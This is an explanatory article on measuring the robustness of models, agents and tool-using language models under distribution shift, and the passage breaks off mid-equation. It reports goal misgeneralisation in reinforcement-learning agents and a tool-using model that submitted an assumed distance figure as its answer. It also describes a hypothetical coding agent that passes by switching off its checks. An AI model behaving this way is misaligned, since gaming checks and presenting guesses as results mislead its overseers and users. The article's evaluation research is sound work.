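# Measuring robustness under distribution shift when outputs are programs, text or action sequences

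## From class labels to open-ended outputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a machine-learning system is trained or tuned and those under which it is tested or used. Data from conditions like those of training are called in-distribution, and other data are called out-of-distribution. A system is robust to a shift to the extent that it keeps working despite it. Robustness is easiest to measure for classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, and most established measures come from work on image classifiers. There is no fixed list of possible outputs when a system writes programs, answers questions in text or acts as a software agent.

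*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use. One of them, a standard image example, holds about 203,000 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the task is to name the animal. A model trained on photographs from some of the cameras scored a macro F1 of 47.0 on new photographs from those cameras, and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras, where the angle, lighting and background differ. Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

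Another of the ten datasets contains Python files from 8,421 public repositories. The model has to predict the next token, meaning the next name or symbol in the file. Accuracy on class and method names was 75.4% in repositories that had contributed training data and 67.9% in other repositories.

### Scoring a classifier under shift

A classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. The simplest measure of robustness is the accuracy gap, in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy, which is 7.5 points for the code model. But the gap may exist only because the new data is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The heads are harder to pick out where wheat grows more densely, even for a model trained on such fields. They therefore hold the test data fixed and vary the training data. On the wheat photographs,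 a model whose training data included some of the test regions scored 63.3, while a model trained without those regions scored 49.6, so harder photographs cannot explain the difference. For the cameras and repositories, they split the sources at random, which should make the two sides about equally difficult, so the accuracy gap is an adequate measure there.

Even a careful copy of a test set can be harder than the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, from the same source and by the same procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set, and sampling error could account for only about one point. The models did not seem to have overfitted to the old test set, since their ranking barely changed and the better models lost slightly less. The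 researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, and they recovered the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

The gap also mixes robustness with general ability. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate this with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both test sets, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To separate the two properties they defined effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts:

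$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{out}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(f))$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\beta(x)$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from 78 standard ImageNet models. Because accuracy cannot pass 100%, a straight line fits better after a transformation that stretches the two ends of the scale. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted curve as

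$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where expit reverses logit, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and offset of the line.

The scores that Recht and colleagues published give a worked example. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the old ImageNet test set and 44.0% on the new one. PNASNet, the best model on the old set, scored 82.9% and 72.2%. A real fit uses dozens of models, but a line through these two keeps the arithmetic short. On the logit scale, it has $w \approx 0.91$ and $b \approx -0.48$. VGG-19 scored 74.2% on the old set, which is 1.06 on the logit scale. The line maps this to 0.48, and expit converts that to a predicted accuracy of about 61.8%. VGG-19 scored 61.9% on the new set, so its effective robustness is about a tenth of a point, which is negligible. A hypothetical model with the same 74.2% on the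 old set and 66% on the new one would have $\rho \approx 4.2$ points.

A model with a high $\rho$ can still have low accuracy under shift. On one test of near-identical video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to withstand deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 networks with that training were on average 8.5 points less accurate under the shift than the same networks without it.

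### The line and its exceptions

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models fall near a line, and for some years they seemed to in almost every test. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that techniques meant to add robustness rarely moved a model above the trend for natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, which gained a point or two on the rebuilt ImageNet set. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to satellite images, wildlife camera photos and the poses of household objects, using more than 3,000 trained models. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models on the satellite images and more than 99% on the rebuilt ImageNet set. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, only moved it along the line.

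The same pattern appears in text. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on one familiar and fifteen unfamiliar sets of questions. Most followed a common trend between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy. Models that worked from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning (further training on the task), did much better on the unfamiliar questions than the trend predicted. The best of those given a few examples in the prompt roughly matched the best fine-tuned model on the unfamiliar questions, despite trailing it by more than 10 points on the familiar ones. Fine-tuning seems to remove this advantage. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that image models rose above the trend line partway through fine-tuning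 and fell back towards it by the end, even though accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data kept improving.

Miller and colleagues offer a toy model to explain why accuracies before and after a shift should fall on a line. The model treats two classes as round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift rescales the distance between the clouds by a factor $\alpha$, rescales their spread by $\gamma$, and adds a push in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the two accuracies, on a scale much like the logit, lie close to a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the deviation from the line shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The model also suggests that the linear relationship should break down when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. In a test on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, the linear fit was poor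 for noise of equal strength in every direction ($R^2 = 0.44$) and good for noise with the same covariance as the photographs ($R^2 = 0.93$).

In earlier work on tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at a new hospital. In 2023 Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same slides and found models that traded accuracy at the original hospitals for accuracy at the new one. They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets and argued that earlier studies had missed them by sampling too narrow a range of models. When they kept only models trained for one fixed length of time and plotted them all together, the trade-off was no longer visible.

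Noisy labels can produce the same reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) corrupted many of the labels on satellite images in which region was a misleading clue to the label. Among models that had memorised the bad labels, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, while models that had not memorised them showed the usual positive trend.

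A more recent result is the hardest to reconcile with the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Among chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole set and −0.60 over a subset containing 77% of it. Although the subsets were found by searching for negative correlations, the reversal also held for models not used in the search, and random subsets kept the positive trend. The share of examples affected varies widely. On a benchmark of objects in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clear reversal held about 6% of the images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*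 goes further and attributes the line to benchmarks that leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to contain.

The line is specific to a particular shift, test set and population of models, so anyone using $\rho$ has to check that the line exists for theirs. Even if $\rho$ is near zero on the whole test set, a model can have serious problems on part of it.

### What label-based scores assume

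Both the gap and $\rho$ require each input to have one correct label and the label set to stay the same under the shift. Image benchmarks meet these conditions so routinely that they are easy to forget. Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap. ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and they compared the two datasets only on those classes. The line was noisier for a video dataset whose categories matched ImageNet's poorly.

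Accuracy also counts all errors equally, so confusing two breeds of terrier lowers a classifier's score as much as confusing a pedestrian with a road sign. Koh and colleagues partly correct for this by reporting results for the worst-performing group on some datasets, but each mistake within a group still has the same weight.

The assumption that is easiest to miss is that we know what the models were trained on. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when the test set was built from YFCC. Each group seemed to gain when the reference data differed from its own training data, because its in-distribution score was then too low, and so was the score under shift that the fitted line predicted from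 it. Fitting on two reference sets at once removed most of this effect. On one variant of CIFAR-10, the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6. Developers of language models seldom disclose everything they trained on, so even choosing the reference sets is a problem.

### Programs, texts and action sequences

An output is open-ended when many different answers are acceptable and no complete list of them exists. The code-completion task above is not quite open-ended, because the scorer accepts only the token that appears in the file. If the task is instead to write a whole function, there is no longer a single right answer. For example, a program can find the largest number in a list by sorting the list and taking the last item, or by going through the list and keeping track of the largest number so far. The two programs have almost no text in common. Changing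 one "greater than" sign to "less than" in the second program makes it return the smallest number, even though its text is still almost identical to that of a correct solution.

Researchers first evaluated generated programs by comparing them with a reference solution. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists the measures they borrowed from work on text, among them exact match and BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) argued against these measures, reporting that programs that behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than programs that behaved the same. The paper instead scored functional correctness, which is whether a program does what the task requires when run, however it is written.

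Programs violate the other assumptions too. A new version of a library may drop a function, so that a previously correct program crashes even though the task has not changed. Errors range in severity from an obvious crash to a wrong total that goes unnoticed. An exercise meant to fall outside the training distribution may have appeared many times in the public web pages the model was trained on.

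Text can be partly right. Awadalla and colleagues could score answers by word overlap because their questions had short reference answers, usually a name or a phrase. A summary of a court ruling has no such reference. It can be accurate but unreadable, or fluent but contain an invented date, and that date may matter more than everything else in the summary. A shift can also change which texts are acceptable. For example, the same advice on returning a faulty kettle may be right in one country and wrong in another.

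Action sequences add a complication that photographs and paragraphs don't have, because the system's own choices affect its later inputs. Suppose an agent is buying a train ticket on a website. One wrong click can lead to a page that a better agent would never have seen, so no fixed set of inputs can be labelled in advance, and one early error can cause many later ones. Many different sequences of clicks would buy the ticket, but some would also charge the card twice. If the site moves a button, a recording of last week's correct clicks is no longer correct, even though the traveller still wants the same ticket.

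### The oracle

An oracle is whatever decides if an output is acceptable. It may be a test suite, a check on the final state of a system, a person or another model. Image benchmarks need their oracle only once, when the labels are set. Recht and colleagues paid crowd workers to confirm the labels of their new ImageNet photographs, and any number of models could then be graded against those labels. An oracle for open-ended outputs has to judge every system's outputs afresh, because nobody has seen them before the system produces them.

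Sometimes no oracle exists. Nobody knows flood levels in advance, so a program's forecast of them can be checked with certainty only once the actual levels are known. More often the oracle is partial. A test suite tries only some of an unlimited number of inputs, and a check that an agent bought a ticket may miss that the buyer was charged twice.

A partial oracle can also fail more often under the shift than before it. Suppose a system produces acceptable outputs 80% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, and the oracle never accepts a bad output. If the oracle accepts every good output on familiar tasks but only seven in eight on unfamiliar ones, the measured score falls from 80% to 70% solely because of the oracle's errors.

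The scoring method depends largely on what kind of oracle is available. For programs and many action sequences, the tester can run the output and inspect the result. Without a reliable check on single outputs, the tester can compare outputs with one another, for example the answers to a question and to its paraphrase. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the comparison can miss errors that both answers share. For long texts, a language model can grade the outputs in place of a human reader, though this judge model introduces errors of its own. A system may also stay competent under the shift but pursue the wrong goal. To detect this, the tester has to construct a situation in which the intended goal and its rival call for different behaviour, and observe which goal the system's behaviour serves.

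## Why a fall in accuracy cannot show competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and lava pits to reach a coin. Suppose two agents train on levels where the coin is always at the far right, then play shifted levels where it can be anywhere. Each agent gets the coin in 95 of 100 levels like those it trained on and in 30 of 100 shifted levels. On the shifted levels, Agent A mostly dies or gets stuck, while Agent B mostly avoids every obstacle but runs past the coin to the end of the level.

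The accuracy gap is 65 points for both agents. Effective robustness cannot separate them either, because it depends only on the two accuracies, which they share. If the trend among other agents predicts 60% on shifted levels for an agent with 95% on familiar ones, then $\rho = 30 - 60 = -30$ points for A and for B, and any other trend line would also give them equal values. The tester has to record how each level ended:

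| How the shifted level ended | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Got the coin | 30 | 30 |
| Died or got stuck on the way | 62 | 8 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 8 | 62 |

Most of A's failures are capability failures, meaning that the system no longer acts competently under the shift. Most of B's are goal misgeneralisation: the system stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Goal" here is a description of behaviour. B has the goal of reaching the end of the level in the sense that this description predicts what B does, whether or not anything inside its network represents such a goal. (Formal tests exist for when the description is warranted.)

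In general, let $s$ be the share of levels in which an agent succeeds, $c$ the share with a capability failure and $g$ the share in which it competently does something else. Then

$$s + c + g = 1$$

and accuracy is just $s$. It fixes the sum $c + g$ and leaves the split open, so at $s = 0.30$ the value of $g$ can be anything from 0 to 0.70. A high score does at least limit how often the wrong goal costs the agent the coin. It doesn't limit how often the agent pursues that goal, since an agent heading for the far end will sometimes run into the coin on its way.

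### The CoinRun experiments

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. After training on 100,000 generated levels with the coin at the far right, the agent played levels with the coin in a random place. It generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The researchers counted how often the agent died or got stuck separately from how often it missed the coin and reached the end.

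They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. As this share rose, the agents ran past the coin less often. Judging by the published chart, 2% was enough to cut these misses to about a third, but deaths and stuck runs became more common. The success rate alone would have understated how much the agents' goal had changed, because the extra deaths offset part of the improvement.

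For comparison, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues caused a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

Some of the remaining successes are accidents. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 shifted levels, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's extra 3.63 points may come from dodging monsters and lava better, so its score need not indicate partial robustness. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as with a visible coin, so it seems to have collected coins mainly by bumping into them.

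These percentages depend heavily on how the tester scores a run. Armstrong and colleagues note that their figures differ a good deal from those in the earlier chart, and that one of the chart's authors attributed this to a different baseline.

The same high baseline can make a real improvement look small. Armstrong and colleagues used their method, ACE, to derive two candidate goals from unlabelled play on shifted levels, and a person picked the right one. The retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, only about 12.6 points more than the standard agent. But it exceeded the script's score by 16.20 points, compared with 3.63 for the standard agent. The retrained agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

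Even a table of outcomes can be misleading. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the standard agent stopped on the left, in front of some monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. The standard agent's run would count as "stuck", but it may have got stuck only because it was trying to pass the monsters and continue right. Timeouts are also ambiguous. In the recordings on DeepMind's page *coinrun videos*, an agent that reaches the end without the coin stays in the level until time runs out and scores zero. A log that records only "timed out" would not distinguish this run from one that stalled halfway, so the log should also record the agent's final position.

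"Reach the end" was also too coarse a description of the goal. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore fits its actions better. Yet the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The ordinary test levels could not have revealed this mismatch, because moving right and going to the wall look the same when the wall is solid.

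### Mazes, keys and chests

In a second game, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. As in CoinRun, the agent had learned to go to a position rather than to the object usually found there.

In another maze experiment, the training reward was an object that always had the same colour and shape but was placed at random. The test mazes held two objects, one with the familiar colour and one with the familiar shape, and the agent chose colour over shape in 89% of 102 trials. Its accuracy was therefore 89% if the designer meant it to seek the colour, but at most 11% if the designer meant the shape. The training reward did not distinguish between these goals, because every training object had both features.

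The 89% may partly reflect what the agent could see. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined a version in which agents learned to reach a yellow line and then faced a yellow gem and a red line. Shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines disappear about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the mazes to remove this difference and trained over 1,000 agents.

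Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave each agent two scores. Capability was the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first. When one of the two objects was invisible, an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

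Researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. Most remained capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem, mostly without losing speed. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and the researchers think the agents that went for the green line had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel. The evidence only partly supports this, since in simpler mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

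More recently, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite bias in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 108 maze agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded whether each run ended at one object, the other or neither. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, so Koch and colleagues' result does not hold for agents in general. After fitting one score per object for each agent, the researchers could predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of pairs left out of the fit. Agents trained on one object and then on another kept some of their attraction to features of the first, even when the second object lacked them.

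In the keys-and-chests game, an agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each key opens one chest. Collecting keys, the wrong goal, is therefore a step towards the right one. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, it went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen. Its reward was much lower than in training, but the reward alone could not show whether the agent was hoarding keys or getting lost.

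Shah and colleagues found a milder case in a game where an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step runs almost always had monsters nearby during training. In 200-step runs, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples than it could have, though it still gathered some. An agent trained on 200-step runs switched to apples once the monsters were gone. The first agent pursued the wrong goal only in part, and a tester who counted only apples would miss that it was still collecting shields.

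### Equal failure rates, unequal harm

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows most clearly that the kind of failure matters, because a single agent failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from run to run. It gained reward for a correct visit and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

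When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Doing nothing useful in this world usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its reward falling. Its final reward was far lower than that of an agent that moved at random. If the tester had checked only whether the agent completed the correct order, each run would have counted as one failure.

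Competence made the second result worse because the agent had to navigate well to reach so many wrong spheres. Koch and colleagues argue from this that incompetence can cause at most accidents, while an agent that competently pursues a wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly. This ranking does not always hold. Their own example of an accident, a self-driving car that fails to brake, can kill someone, and in CoinRun an agent that waits at the end wall does no more damage than one that falls into lava. The difference in harm depends on which states a competent agent can reach and how harmful those states are, so a tester has to score the harm as well as the failures.

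The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the consequences of its actions and one predicting reward. A better model of consequences should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased towards the wrong goal, better planning can make the agent more effective at pursuing that goal.

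More training of the same kind might help Agent A, but it may do nothing for Agent B, since running to the end and getting the coin earn the same reward on those levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made this argument precise. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can fall short on the intended one there by more than some amount $C$. Scale the reward so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. On all other levels the wrong-goal policy loses nothing, and on distinguishing levels it loses at most 1, so its average training score is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, then the wrong-goal policy is good enough whenever

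$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

After a shift that raises the share of distinguishing levels to $\beta$, such a policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average.

Agent B scores 95% on familiar levels, so its slack is about 0.05 if a perfect score is possible. By this argument, up to one training level in twenty could have had a misplaced coin without ruling B out. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In Koch and colleagues' experiment, misplacing the coin in one level in fifty substantially changed the agents' behaviour, so rare levels can affect training more than they would in the worst case.

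### Shortcuts in image classifiers

One objection is that classifiers also pursue wrong goals, and that researchers have used labels to detect this. Shah and colleagues collect several cases from earlier work. A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another classifier, trained on pictures in which the wolves always stood in snow, classified any animal in snow as a wolf and any other animal as a husky. Shah and colleagues suggest reading such shortcuts as misgeneralised goals, such as detecting snow instead of wolves.

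A confusion matrix can expose many shortcuts of this kind. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so a systematic error is concentrated in one cell while random errors spread along the row. With only two classes, even plain accuracy can be enough. A snow detector tested on huskies in snow and wolves on grass would get nearly everything wrong, whereas guessing would get half right. A score well below chance is good evidence of a systematic error, as it was for the agent that followed the bad partner. A higher score does not rule one out, because an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still succeed by accident, as happened in CoinRun.

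Cue-conflict tests go further by building the disagreement into each image. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 network put 63.9% of its confidence on "Indian elephant". Its next guesses were indri, a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and black swan at 9.6%. The original test, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes it, has 1,280 such images covering 16 broad classes. Its summary measure is

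$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. If shape is the intended cue, accuracy would be $n_s/1280$, and an answer of "elephant" would count the same as an answer of "teapot". Shape bias separates the texture answers from the rest, which is the same move as separating Agent B's runs to the end from its deaths.

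Shape bias also leaves out answers that match neither cue. Suppose one network gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 480 others, while a second gives 20, 60 and 1,200. Both have a shape bias of 25%, although the second recognises almost nothing. Interpreting shape bias therefore requires all three counts. Brown and Young likewise kept "neither" as an outcome in the mazes.

Researchers also dispute whether the original images give the two cues an equal chance. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as more of the textured background was restored. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the texture cue includes colour and pieces of outline, and takes up more of the image than the shape does. As with the shrunken lines in the maze, a system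 may follow one cue because the test makes the other hard to detect, so the tester should first check that the system can use each cue alone.

These disputes concern how strongly networks favour texture, and they don't refute the objection that fixed labels can reveal a systematic shortcut. The aggregate score can hide the shortcut because it adds every kind of wrong answer into one total. Pooling examples can have a similar effect. In the chest X-ray data, Salaudeen and colleagues found the reversal in subsets, but it disappeared when they pooled the whole test set.

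### What open-ended outputs add

A classifier's confusion matrix has a fixed set of cells before the test begins. With sixteen classes there are 256 cells, and a tester who has never thought of texture may still notice that the classifier keeps labelling cats as elephants. Open-ended outputs have no such predefined categories. Someone has to think of "reached the end without the coin" as a category, or notice it while watching recordings, before anyone can count it.

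Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When then given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. A tester who marked only the final answer would miss the needless question, and the measured accuracy might not fall.

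Competence is also harder to define. A single wrong label from a classifier gives little sign of whether a shortcut or confusion produced it. An action sequence contains more evidence, so one run in which an agent clears six obstacles and then stops at the wrong place suggests that its skills survived the shift. But the tester has to decide which skills count and measure them separately from success. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could use the number of steps as that measure because every maze had the same size and no dead ends. For an agent that books travel or edits a code repository, a short run may mean that it worked efficiently or that it gave up early.

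Programs and agents can also cause a wider range of harm than classifiers. A classifier can output only the labels on its list, and the damage depends on what people or other systems do with them. A program can delete files when it runs, and an agent can send messages or spend money before anyone has scored its output. Two coding agents might have the same 70% pass rate even though one fails by submitting code that doesn't compile and the other by submitting working code that switches off the checks it was supposed to pass.

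## Choosing the shift and fixing what counts as success

Before running a test, a tester should write down what changes between the two conditions, what stays the same, and which outputs are acceptable after the change. The last is the easiest to forget. Suppose an agent answers questions about places by calling lookup tools, and one tool stops working. The agent should switch to another tool and answer as before if one can supply the same fact, and otherwise say that it cannot answer. An oracle that always expects the original answer would mark every correct response in the second case as wrong.

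### When the right behaviour changes

A task-preserving change leaves the set of acceptable outputs the same. Renaming a tool preserves the task if the tool's description still explains what it does. Other changes alter the set. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted a necessary fact from some questions. One became "What is the adname for?", which used the database's word for a district ("adname") but named no place. The correct response was now to decline, but one model answered "adname". In other tasks, a tool failed and had no substitute. One model detected that the distance tool was unavailable, proposed assuming about 10,000 metres, and submitted that figure as its answer.

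When a question lacks a fact needed to answer it, an agent may acceptably decline, ask for the fact, or give an estimate labelled as one. A traveller might find a labelled estimate useful, while a program that reads only the final number would treat it as a measurement. The tester has to decide which responses are acceptable before seeing any outputs. The test also needs matching questions that do have answers, because otherwise an agent that declines everything would get a perfect score.

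Whether a change preserves the task can depend on what the tester counts as the output. Lv and colleagues changed one of their tools to return a tenth of a ticket's price instead of half. For a ticket that costs 188, the result drops from 94 to 18.8, and the agent must multiply by ten instead of two. The final answer should still be 188, so the change preserves the task if the tester scores only that answer, but not if the tester also scores the steps.

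### Sources of shift in reinforcement learning

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent earns a reward $r$. The joint probability of these is

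$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

At the start of a run, $p(s)$ is the distribution of initial states. Each of the five factors can change separately. Wibowo and colleagues changed them one at a time in a simple world, a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target:

| Source | Factor | Change in the grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
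| Observations | $p(o \mid s)$ | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | The agent's scores for each action lose precision |
| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The obstacles move at every step instead of standing still |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | Rewards for a step, a collision and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 |

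A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its implementation can change without further training, for example when an engineer compresses a network to run on cheaper hardware. In this scheme, moving the coin in CoinRun changes the initial states.

A change in reward needs particular care because it may change the task. In the grid, the penalty for a collision used to equal the penalty for 100,000 steps and now equals the penalty for ten. Where obstacles are hard to see, a long detour around them could be right under the old reward and wasteful under the new one.

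The taxonomy defines a shift by what changed in the process, which can differ from what appears in the data. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera now produces a mirror image. It sees "left" 70% of the time in both conditions, so a tester who compared only the images would find no shift. A tester could also infer a shift when none has occurred. For example, obstacles that have always moved by a fixed rule produce new observations at every step, but a shift occurs only when the rule changes.

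The tester should also record whether the agent keeps learning after the change, as it did in the grid experiments. Over the 150 runs after the obstacles began to move, agents trained with the DQN algorithm reached the target 80% of the time on average, and agents trained with the PPO algorithm 46%. After the change to the view, the averages were 44% for DQN and 76% for PPO. Results varied a lot between the five repetitions, but a tester who had tried only one of these shifts could have judged either algorithm more robust, depending on which one they tried.

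The same reversal occurs when learning has stopped. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for robot hands controlled from images, estimating the original scores from charts. The training method PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate under strong colour changes and 81% under strong camera changes, while SGQN lost 64% and 43%. They also classified eleven illustrative studies of robustness and adaptation, none of which had tested a change in observations or in policy implementation.

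### Sources of shift for tool-using agents

For language models that call tools, Lv and colleagues consider four sources of shift: the user's query, the available actions (the tools and their rules), the observations that the tools return, and the domain, where all of these change together. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer questions about places in Beijing using twelve tools. The first was trained to imitate worked examples, and the second was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward mostly for correct answers. On questions like those in training, they scored about 82% and 91% respectively. The table shows how much of that accuracy, as a share, each version kept under some of the shifts.

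| Change | Source | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant chat around the question | Query | 91% | 67% |
| Distance tool renamed with a random code | Action | 73% | 96% |
| Order in which tools depend on each other reversed | Action | 48% | 48% |
| Distance tool fails and its error message names a substitute | Observation | 71% | 97% |
| Places replaced by medical facilities | Domain | 72% | 96% |

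The reinforcement-learning version looks much more robust than the imitation version except when the questions are chatty, where its accuracy falls to 61% and the imitation version's only to 75%. The model is old and small, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The lack of a single ranking is more likely to hold for them, because the shifts require different skills, such as reading the documentation when a tool is renamed or making a new plan when dependencies are reversed.

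Training that makes a model robust to one shift can leave it vulnerable to another, even when both shifts come from the same source. Lv and colleagues retrained the imitation version with examples of recovery from tool errors. This cut its loss on tasks where an error message named a substitute from 45.3 points to 3.2, but the model declined to answer only 1.7% of the time when a failed tool had no substitute. Training it instead on examples of unrecoverable errors raised that rate to 99.2%, but left a loss of 36.5 points on the tasks with substitutes.

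Errors spread in these tasks because the agent chooses each action from the whole history of the run:

$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

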